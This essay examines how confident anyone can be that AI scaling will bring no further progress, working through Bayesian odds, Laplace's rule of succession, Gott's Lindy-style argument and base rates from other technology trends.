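# How confident anyone can be that AI scaling will bring no further progress, and what counts as evidence

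## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Scaling means increasing the computing power, data or model size used to build or run an AI system. It has driven much of the progress since 2018 in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some people are now almost certain that scaling will bring no further progress, and others are about as sure that progress will continue. Both are strong claims about probability. Many sceptics think a slowdown is likely but still see a meaningful chance that progress will continue, and the arguments that support their view may do little to justify being 99% sure.

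In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models have recently improved roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The claim therefore has to be that progress will stop from here, since it is hard to argue from this record that it stopped some time ago.

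How sure someone is that scaling will bring no further progress affects what it makes sense to do. Suppose a government can pay C now to prepare for much more capable AI, and will lose L if such AI arrives and the government is unprepared. If preparing would prevent the whole loss, it is worth paying for whenever the probability of further progress exceeds C/L. An official who is 80% sure that progress is over should pay up to a fifth of L. At 99%, the limit falls to a hundredth of L, and at 99.99% to a ten-thousandth, which for most budgets means doing nothing.

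Planners still consider several outcomes for AI, which they would have little reason to do if they were 99% sure that progress would stall. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning tool from the British government's science office, GO-Science, gives departments five scenarios for testing their policies. Two assume that progress slows by 2030, two that it continues and one that it takes off. GO-Science attaches no probabilities to them. Even in the slow scenarios, it expects that developers could still gain capability by finding new ways to build AI into products, so none of the five describes a full stop. The OECD does include a stall among its four plausible scenarios for 2030, according to its *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

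### What there is to scale

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across enormous amounts of text. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining scaling. Between GPT-1 and GPT-4, OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining by a factor of about a million while keeping the method more or less the same. GPT-4.5 increased it by another factor of ten, and OpenAI then quietly retired the model.

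Companies liked pretraining because it was a safe way to spend money. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that text is plentiful, nobody has to think hard about which of it to use, and a bigger run reliably gives a better model. Researchers could also fit scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Patel knew of no comparably clean relationship for what followed pretraining.

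Reinforcement learning (RL) training came next. The model attempts a problem, perhaps taking many thousands of steps, and produces an answer. A grader scores the answer, and the training procedure uses that score to make the steps behind good answers more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the grading. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects this limit with models' weakness at work that takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

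Inference scaling spends more computing power on each answer without changing the trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as letting models generate intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and attributes part of the previous year's gains to it. A developer pays for training once but for inference every time somebody asks a question, so the costs differ from those of scaling up training even where the benefit looks the same.

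A common measure of results in this debate is a system's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, setting the scale by timing professionals on most of the tasks. A person takes three seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script, 56 minutes to write a program that converts data from one format to another with only examples to show the rules, and eight hours to speed up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code. The time horizon of the leading models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to METR figures that GO-Science cites. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that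 capabilities were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. A time horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Four claims that pass for one

"Scaling is over" can mean at least four things:

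- More pretraining no longer helps much.
- No kind of scaling helps much, whether of pretraining, RL training or inference.
- AI capability stops advancing, by any route.
- AI will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) by some given date. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though definitions differ.

The claim that capability stops advancing is by far the strongest. If it is true, no kind of scaling helps, so more pretraining does not help either. It also means that AGI will not arrive while the stoppage lasts, assuming it is not already here. None of these implications holds in reverse.

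The probability that progress stops is the product of three probabilities: that more pretraining will bring no further gains, that the other kinds of scaling won't either if pretraining doesn't, and that nothing else can raise capability if all scaling has stopped working. For the product to reach 99%, each of the three must be at least 99%. Someone who assigns them 95%, 70% and 50%, which is already a pessimistic view of scaling, gets about 33%.

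AI models can keep improving even when the gains from scaling up pretraining stall. In November 2024 Sutskever told Reuters that those gains had levelled off, and leaks from the leading companies suggested the same. Prominent sceptics announced that deep learning was hitting a wall. Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* replied that pretraining is only one part of AI development. OpenAI's record supports that reply. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one unchanged pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months drew its gains entirely from RL and other training done after pretraining.

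(Whether pretraining is spent is itself in dispute. SemiAnalysis adds that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google got significant gains from scaling it up over the same period. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, blamed the pause on a temporary glut of cheaper options; pretraining "isn't dead", McGrew wrote in a post that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes.)

There is a serious case for the broader claim that no kind of scaling helps much. Ord argues that RL training is extremely inefficient, so developers cannot keep multiplying it for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, answered that the data on RL scaling are thin and that RL methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It added that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, which makes heavy inference less of a burden than it first appears.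 Even if Ord is right, better algorithms would still be a way forward, and that is Sutskever's position. He told Patel that pretraining data are finite, and that he did not believe a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, though it would be "different, for sure". He concluded that the field had returned to an age of research "with big computers", and he has founded a company on the expectation that AI will get much better.

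Disappointed AGI forecasts have the same gap, because people can have reason to expect AGI later even while measured progress is speeding up. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments that progress in 2025 would be fast enough to bring time horizons of eight hours by August. That did not happen, and large increases in RL training produced no great jump, so anyone who had been counting on one had reason to expect AGI later. Yet the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record.

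More recently, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared influential forecasts of imminent superintelligence with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times as long when estimated from benchmark scores as it was in OpenAI's data. If Naam is right, some well-known forecasts predict superintelligence far too early. But in his comparison, OpenAI's internal figure still grew between June and October, though much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

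The claim that capability will stop improving needs a time frame and a measure of progress before anyone can assign it a probability. It could mean a two-year lull while researchers look for the next technique, or a permanent ceiling. The lull is at least as probable, since a permanent ceiling would include it. If progress means a higher score on some hard test, a trivial gain refutes the claim. If it means a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, several years of steady improvement might not. Two people who both say "99%" may therefore disagree about very little, or may be talking about different things.

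### Credence and odds

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. The prior is their credence before they consider a piece of evidence, and the posterior is their credence afterwards. Odds are easier to use than percentages when working out how far a piece of evidence should change a credence. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

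The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule says that the odds of the claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence that fits a claim very well is still weak if it also fits the rival claim fairly well. Suppose someone gives 20% to the claim that AI progress has stopped, and then a leading company releases a disappointing model. Suppose also that the chance of such a release was 90% if progress has stopped and 30% if it has not, since companies also misjudge products in good times. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so prior odds of 1 to 4 become posterior odds of 3 to 4. That is a credence of 3/7, or about 43%, which is more than double the original 20% but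 still below half. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the same numbers in an example about a medical test and a sick patient.

Becoming nearly certain would take more evidence. The table shows how many disappointing releases, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, a person starting from the same odds of 1 to 4 would need to see to reach each level of confidence.

| Credence | Odds for the claim | Total likelihood ratio needed from 1 to 4 | Releases needed |
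|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 36 | 4 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 396 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 3,996 | 8 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 39,996 | 10 |

In odds, each row is about ten times as strong a claim as the one above it, though the last three rows look almost alike as percentages. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes slightly more evidence than going from 50% to 90%. People in this debate argue over odds as long as those in the bottom row. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* suggests taking logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition and makes it easier to see how evidence accumulates. In the table, each additional nine takes about two more releases.

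The count assumes that the releases are independent, meaning that whether or not progress has stopped, one bad release doesn't make another more likely. Real releases are seldom independent. If three companies have bad releases in the same season because they all relied on the same supply of text or misjudged the same technique, the second and third add little evidence to the first, and multiplying by 3 each time badly overstates the case. An optimist can make the same mistake by counting a dozen rising benchmark scores as a dozen separate proofs, when one improvement in training may explain them all.

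Odds also make it easy to calculate how much contrary evidence should lower someone's confidence. Suppose an AI system does something that is 20 times as probable if progress is continuing as it is if progress has stopped. A person who was 99% confident that progress had stopped should fall to about 5 to 1, or 83%. A person at 99.99% should fall only to 500 to 1, or 99.8%, but three such results, if independent, should lower that person to 56%. Anyone who stays at 99.99% after all three must have very strong evidence on the other side, or did not mean the number literally.

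### The outside view and the inside view

Bayes' rule needs a prior, which forecasters get in two main ways. The outside view starts from how long similar trends lasted and how often people who predicted the end of one were right. The inside view starts from the causes at work in the particular case. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the inside view with an epidemic. A forecaster can work out its course from how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to be cured and how many people can still catch it. Someone who knew none of that would have to rely on how epidemics usually go.

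AI falls between the two. Alexander observes that forecasters understand some of the causes well, such as how data centres work and what they cost to build. They understand others only partly. Researchers have kept finding new sources of training data, for example, but nobody can say how long that will continue. Other things remain unclear, including why scaling laws hold at all and whether they might stop holding. He asks anyone confident that the trend will break to say which method they are relying on. If they have a model of the causes, it should include the obvious quantities, such as the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and they should be able to say where other people's models go wrong. If they have no such model and are treating AI as a black box, their forecast has to start from what one should expect of a trend when one knows only how long it has lasted.

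## How long a trend should be expected to last when nothing else is known

AI systems have become more capable with scale for about seven years. A forecaster who knows only that, and nothing about the chips, data, money or methods behind the trend, can still use its age to estimate the probability that it will continue. There are several rules for doing this, and the best known all give a chance of about one in five that the trend will end within the next two years.

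### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising each day, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start. Each sunrise shifts belief towards the higher values. After n sunrises in n days, the chance that it rises the next day is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

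The chance of m more in a row is a product, in which each new sunrise counts as evidence for the next.

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

Laplace took the Earth to be 5,000 years old and so put the chance that the sun would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). He added that this figure was only for someone ignorant of why the sun rises, and that anyone who understood the mechanism should be far more confident that it would rise.

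For AI, seven straight years of improvement give an 8/10 chance that improvement continues for two more, and so a 20% chance that it ends in that time. Counting in months changes the chance of continuing to 85/109 and the chance of ending to 22%. The difference is small here, but the answer should not depend on the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives an example with a larger difference, in which two seismologists have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another decade without an earthquake at 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%.

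The seismologists disagree because they unknowingly began from different assumptions. Before any data come in, Laplace's method gives a decade without an earthquake a chance of 1/2 if the decade is treated as one trial, but only 1/11 if it is treated as ten one-year trials. Sevilla and Erdil avoid having to choose a trial length by dividing time into ever smaller intervals. As the intervals shrink, the chance that a process that has lasted for a time T will last a further y approaches T/(T + y). A seven-year trend therefore has a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years, and a 22.2% chance of ending within them.

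### Gott's argument

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, had reached the same formula by another route. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and recalled in *A grim reckoning* (1997) that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations. He reasoned that his visit had not come at a special moment in the Wall's history, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If a quarter of that life was over, the Wall would stand for three times its current age, or 24 more years. If three quarters were over, it would stand for a third of its current age, or two and two-thirds more years. He told a friend, with 50% confidence, that the Wall would last for a further period between those two figures. It came down 20 years later, and in 1993 he published the argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our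 future prospects*.

The general version takes a few lines. Let r be the share of a trend's life that has already passed. If the observer arrives at a random moment, r is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend of age T has a total life of T/r, so it lasts at least y more years whenever T/r is at least T + y, which means whenever r is no greater than T/(T + y). The chance of that is simply

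P(at least y more years) = T/(T + y)

Alexander illustrates the idea with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers would not expect the first to erupt within the hour but would have good reason to wait at the second. By the formula, the second geyser has a 60/70, or 86%, chance of erupting within the hour.

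### Lindy's law and the seven-year example

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that a thing of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers and a delicatessen called Lindy's. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) points out that the law has conflicting versions. If the median remaining life always equals the age, the law is Gott's formula, which gives a thing of age T a 1/2 chance of lasting another T years. If the mean remaining life equals the age, as Mandelbrot stated it, the chance of lasting y more years is the square of Gott's figure. The two versions cannot both hold, because under Gott's formula a few extremely long-lived cases make the mean infinite.

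In the best-known application to AI, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander dates the trend from 2019 and expects it to continue "on average" for another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. The 22% is 2/9, from the median version, so "on average" is imprecise. If seven years were the mean, the chance of the trend ending within two years would be 40%.

Ord also describes a model from the writer Nassim Taleb. In it, everything starts with the same level of health, which drifts up and down at random, and each thing ends when its health hits a floor. The median remaining life is then three times the current age. The table applies all three models to a seven-year-old trend.

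| | Median remaining life equals age (Gott) | Mean remaining life equals age (Mandelbrot) | Random drift (Taleb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an end within 1 year | 12.5% | 23% | 6% |
| Chance of an end within 2 years | 22% | 40% | 12% |
| Chance of an end within 7 years | 50% | 75% | 29% |
| Wait until an end is 99% probable | 693 years | 63 years | about 70,000 years |

The last row shows that a trend's age alone cannot make anyone 99% sure that it will end within a few years. Someone who starts from Gott's 22% chance of an end within two years (odds of 2 to 7) needs further evidence with a total likelihood ratio of about 350 to reach 99%. Age alone also gives little assurance that the trend will continue. Under Gott's formula, 26 days is the longest further period that a seven-year trend is 99% likely to last. The long waits in the row are not forecasts. Ord warns against using these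 curves for extreme probabilities, since Lindy's law may apply only over a limited range, and a quantity that doubled every year for 693 years would grow by a factor of more than 10^208.

Progress can also continue after the trend ends. Alexander's prediction is about when the trend "changes shape", which could mean speeding up, and METR's estimates suggest that AI progress has recently sped up. The 22% covers a speed-up, a slowdown and a full stop, so the chance of a full stop alone must be lower.

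### Why every trend ends, and why that says little about next year

As y grows, T/(T + y) shrinks towards zero, so these rules make it certain that the trend ends eventually. Augustus De Morgan, the English mathematician who promoted Laplace's work, pointed this out in 1847. If 100 cases have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, Laplace's rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining cases going the same way. De Morgan thought this result conflicted with "all our notions", and explained that people usually know more than the count of past cases.

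Laplace's rule gives zero probability to a pattern holding forever, however many cases confirm it. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane avoided this by setting aside part of the prior, half in the simplest case, for the possibility that the pattern is a law without exceptions. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) reconstructs his method. After n confirming cases, the probability of such a law rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2). With ten cases seen and eleven to come, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/2 that all eleven conform, and Haldane's gives 23/24. Haldane's method suits a mathematical conjecture, which may hold for every number. Applied to AI scaling with n = 7, it would give a probability of 8/9 that the trend never ends. Laplace's zero is the better answer here, because 8/9 is absurd for growth that uses up money, electricity and chips.

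Every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential and then levels off. People who expect a stall often point this out, but it isn't enough to predict when the trend will end. Someone who is certain that the trend will end within a century, and thinks each year equally likely, should put the chance of an end in the next two years at 2%.

### How well the rule works

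Gott's formula gives a 95% range for how much longer a thing will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. To test it, he listed the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day *Nature* published his paper. According to Ord, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the range. Gott's other large test covered the 313 heads of state and government in office that day. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), he counted 295 successes and 17 failures, a success rate of 94.6%, with one case undecided.

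These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The top of the range is 1,521 times the bottom, so for a seven-year trend it stretches from about two months to 273 years. A rule could pass that test and still be badly wrong about the next two years. The physicist Carlton Caves also showed that success was close to guaranteed, because in any large group of plays, politicians or dogs picked without regard to age, about half the members are in the first half of their lives. This is true of the group as a whole, but it does not mean that each member has an even chance of reaching twice its current age.

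*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) describes cases where Gott's formula fails. The formula gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a 1/2 chance of living past 100 and a 1/3 chance of living past 150. In another case, a prisoner knows that poison gas will fill the cell when a 30-minute timer runs out, and sees that 20 minutes have passed. The prisoner has ten minutes left, but the formula gives a 2/3 chance of surviving at least ten more.

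According to Caves, the mistake comes when the observer learns the thing's age, T. Before that, the observer is equally likely to be anywhere in the thing's life. Afterwards, only things that have survived to age T remain possible, and how much longer they last depends on how long things of that kind last. If S(t) is the chance that such a thing survives to age t, the chance that it lasts at least y more years is S(T + y)/S(T), which doesn't depend on the observer's random arrival. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that this equals T/(T + y) only for one prior, in which the probability density of a total lifespan L falls as 1/L². A forecaster should adopt that prior only when the process has no identifiable time scale.

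Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, picked the six over ten years old, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. Under Gott's formula, his expected winnings were $3,000. Gott declined, saying "I don't do bets". He also argued that the formula applies to a random dog, and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. All six dogs had died by 2008, and none had doubled its age.

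Ord explains how Gott and Caves can both have a point. Estimating that a thing will last as long again as it already has is always well calibrated across a whole population. If someone made that estimate for every person in every year of their lives, half the estimates would be too high and half too low. But the estimates would be far too low for babies and far too high for the very old. The AI trend is a single case of known age, so calibration across a population does not help much. It matters more whether forecasters know of anything that sets a time scale, and Gott agrees that good statistics on similar things, where they exist, do better than his formula. He replied to Caves that he leaves out the time scale because he does not know it, and that he does not suppose none exists.

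Even a little knowledge can give a better forecast than Gott's rule. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team, had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning it by 2005, according to Caves, while assuming that every team has an equal chance each year gave 26%. They won in 2005. One victory proves little, but the second method was plainly the better one to use beforehand because it took into account the number of teams, which was already known.

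A more demanding test is under way in mathematics. *Measure is unceasing* (2023) applies Laplace's rule to a set of open conjectures and schedules checks after three, five and ten years to count how many have been resolved. A count outside a 99% range would reduce trust in the rule. AI has since helped to prove some conjectures, and the rule can't allow for this because it considers only how long a problem has stood open.

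### Things that wear out

Laplace's rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old an 81/82 chance. The 80-year-old's chance is actually lower than the child's because people age, and sceptics can reasonably ask whether scaling also becomes less likely to continue over time, as each further gain gets more expensive.

The rule can still hold for things that wear out. A thing's hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it ends, given that it has lasted so far. A radioactive atom's hazard rate is constant, so an atom that has survived for an hour is just as likely to decay in the next hour as a new atom of the same isotope. But if an observer does not know which isotope the atom is, each hour it survives is evidence that it is a stable one, and the observer should expect it to last longer. As Ord puts it, "The change is in the observer, not in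 the object being observed." He shows that if every hazard rate up to some maximum is equally probable at the start, the chance of survival comes to follow Gott's formula.

Ord then lets the hazard rise with age. If it grows in proportion to some power b of the age, and only its scale is unknown, the chance of surviving y more years approaches

(T/(T + y))^(b+1)

With b = 0, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Gott's. With b = 1, the hazard doubles when the trend's age doubles, which gives a seven-year trend a 40% chance of ending within two years (the middle column of the table above). For that chance to reach 99%, b would have to be about 17, which means the hazard would have to grow more than 100,000-fold each time the trend's age doubled.

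The formula does not apply to human ageing, because the risk of death rises exponentially in later life. It also does not apply when there is a fixed limit, such as the timer in Caves's example. So a sceptic can reject Lindy's law for AI scaling by showing that scaling faces a limit of this kind and roughly when it will arrive. This requires a model of the causes, not just a general sense that things get harder.

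### When the clock started, and what it counts

The age of a trend depends on the start date chosen. Alexander mentions GPT-1 as an earlier start and dates it to 2017, though OpenAI released it in 2018. A start in 2017 makes the trend nine years old and cuts the two-year chance of an end to 18%. Starting with the birth of AI research in 1956 cuts it to 3%, but progress since then has been far from steady. If the trend is only the RL training behind OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, it is two years old and the chance is 50%. These figures apply to different claims, since RL training could stop producing gains while other sources of progress continued. Because the choice of date can produce almost any answer, a forecaster should decide on the claim first and then choose the start date that fits it.

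A more serious weakness is that the trend's age need not be measured in years either. Suppose that the computing power used for AI grows fourfold every year, and that we measure the trend's age by the total used so far. In two years that total will be 16 times as large, so the formula gives the trend only a 1 in 16 chance of lasting that long. The probability that the trend ends is then 94% within two years and 99% within a little over three.

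The trend's own record is strong evidence against measuring its age in computing power. A trend's chance of lasting from its first birthday to its seventh is 1 in 7 if its age is measured in years, but 1 in 4,096 if it is measured in computing power that grows fourfold a year. Survival is therefore nearly 600 times as probable under the calendar measure, though this calculation assumes that one of the two measures is right. Counting doublings of computing power avoids the problem, because under steady growth the number of doublings rises in proportion to the years.

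### Noticing a trend late

Gott's argument applies only to an observer who arrives at a random moment. He would not use it at a wedding, because the guests have come to see a marriage begin. With AI, observers may instead arrive late. People take little interest in a trend until it has gone on for some time, so most of those who ask how long it will last may be asking near its end.

A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* considers the period leading up to the creation of AI, and argues that if the number of people interested in the question grows exponentially, the median one lives just one doubling before the period ends. If the number of people interested in scaling doubles every two years, the same argument gives a 50% chance that the trend ends within two years, instead of 22%. To reach 99%, their number would have to double about every three and a half months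 for as long as the trend lasts.

Caves's correction also applies to this argument. Longer trends attract more observers in total, so a random observer is more likely to be observing a long one. When the calculation includes this, the two effects cancel, and once the observer knows the trend's age, only the prior for how long such trends last matters. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own place among observers, so it seems fair to let late notice raise the estimate somewhat.

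A simpler version does not depend on counting observers. If the public began paying attention with ChatGPT in late 2022, and the random moment falls somewhere in the period of attention, then the relevant age is about four years and the chance that the trend will end within the next two years is a third. Someone who asks because a new model has just disappointed them is not asking at a random moment. The disappointment is evidence that belongs in the likelihood ratio, so raising the prior for it too would count it twice.

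### Semi-informative priors

Most forecasters know something about the kind of process they are forecasting, even if they know little about the specific case. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found a way to put that knowledge into Laplace's rule. He asked when AGI would arrive, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. With 1956 as the start and 64 years without success, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten, which nobody with experience of ambitious research should have believed.

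Davidson made four inputs explicit: when the clock starts, what counts as a trial, how probable success was on the first trial, and how much weight to give that first estimate relative to the track record. He based the first-trial probability on comparable projects, and favoured a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year. With 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell to 4%. When he allowed for growth in the number of researchers and in computing power, his central estimate became 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. He meant these figures as a reasonable starting point before considering how close AI had come to AGI, and they are much too old to use as a current forecast.

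(A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objects that research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. For the end of a trend the idea is easier to accept, since people can at least count how many trends of a given kind failed to outlast their first year.)

The same method works for the end of scaling. Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one in which the trend ended and one in which it continued. Someone who thinks such trends have only a 1 in 10 chance of ending in their first year can instead add one ending and nine continuations. After seven real years of progress, the chance that the trend ends within two more is then 2/18, or 11%. If the first-year chance is 1 in 20, the result is 7%. Even someone who expected the trend to end almost at once would now put the chance at no more than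 22%, provided they add only one imaginary ending, because seven years of progress are evidence against that expectation.

Getting to 99% takes a far stronger prior, equivalent to having seen 68 comparable trends all end in their first year. Real data can also move the estimate more modestly, as Sevilla and Erdil show with earthquakes in Chile. Seven years after the last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more, that interval alone gave a 52% chance of another within seven and a half years. Adding the dates of the two earthquakes before it raised the chance to 62%, and using a record of 14 earthquakes going back to 1906 lowered it to 56%. For AI, the equivalent data would be the lifespans of other technology trends.

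## Base rates from other trends, and when to set them aside

A forecaster can learn how often steady improvement continues from the records of other technologies, but not from the age of a single trend. Forecasting from such records is called taking the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo argued that people neglect this view because they tend to treat each decision as unique. They instead take the inside view, relying on their own plans and scenarios, and their forecasts are too optimistic.

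Kahneman had done this himself. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel that had spent about a year designing a high-school course on judgment and decision making. He asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague who was a curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

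Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of this forecast was surely a fluke and not evidence for the method. His more general argument for the outside view was that a base rate from a properly chosen class gives a rough estimate, which the forecaster then adjusts for the facts of the case. For example, someone guessing a woman's height should start with the average for women in her city, then guess higher on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

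### Which trends count as similar

Choosing the class properly is the hard part. Any trend belongs to many classes with different base rates, which philosophers call the reference class problem. If AI scaling is an ambitious project, Kahneman's story suggests delay and a fair chance of failure. If it is one more approach to AI, the relevant history includes two "AI winters", roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, when funding and interest collapsed. (Even that class is ambiguous, because chess programs kept getting better through both winters.)

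Sceptics get the most support from ordinary business and economic data. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) describes a method that shrinks a trend by a constant factor in each future period. With a factor of 0.9, all future growth adds up to nine periods' worth at the current rate, and with 0.5 it adds up to one. Gardner and Eddie McKenzie fitted the method to 3,003 series from a forecasting competition, letting the data set the factor. The fit damped the trend in 84% of the series, and in about half of those it left almost no trend. Only about 12% kept a trend at full strength. In an earlier test on 1,001 series, Gardner and McKenzie's *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* found that damping beat straight-line extrapolation, especially at long horizons.

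Someone who knew only that AI capability was a series of numbers might therefore expect its growth to fade. But the method damps a trend when the data are noisy or erratic, and Gardner warns that it may forecast too little growth for series with strong trends. METR's time horizons climb steeply and regularly on a logarithmic scale, so they would probably fall among the 12%.

Telling forecasters to pick the most similar class does not help much, because they need some view of the causes to decide which similarities matter. Forecasts can also differ within a single class. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) compares ways of forecasting the cost of electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. Equally defensible models gave materially different projections even with the same assumed rate of learning.

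### What happened to other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, covering 10 to 39 years each. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind.

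The errors were substantial but grew slowly. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

The two laws performed almost equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. If each 1% of growth in cumulative production cuts cost by ω%, and production grows by r% a year, then cost falls by about ωr% a year, which is Moore's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues found the same near-tie in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), using a different statistical model and 51 products, even though their test gave Wright's law the true figures for future production.

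This matters for AI because developers have increased computing power so steadily that the record so far would look much the same whether capability depended only on the calendar or only on computing power. If growth in computing power halved, a rule like Wright's would halve the yearly improvement, while a rule like Moore's would leave it unchanged. Past technologies give little guidance on which to expect, since annual production in Nagy and colleagues' data rarely fell by much. Their base rate therefore applies mostly to trends whose inputs were still growing. There is some evidence that progress can outlast such growth. Lafond and colleagues cite research by Magee and others in which costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

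### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock. Nothing pulls the cost back to its old line after a shock, so one bad year raises the whole expected path from then on. A forecaster who estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead should expect a squared error of

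K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a shock. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks piling up. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the drift, a mistake that the forecast repeats every year. The two are equal when τ = m. Beyond a horizon as long as the record itself, not knowing the true speed of the trend does more damage than future luck. For AI scaling, with about seven years behind it, that point comes in the early 2030s.

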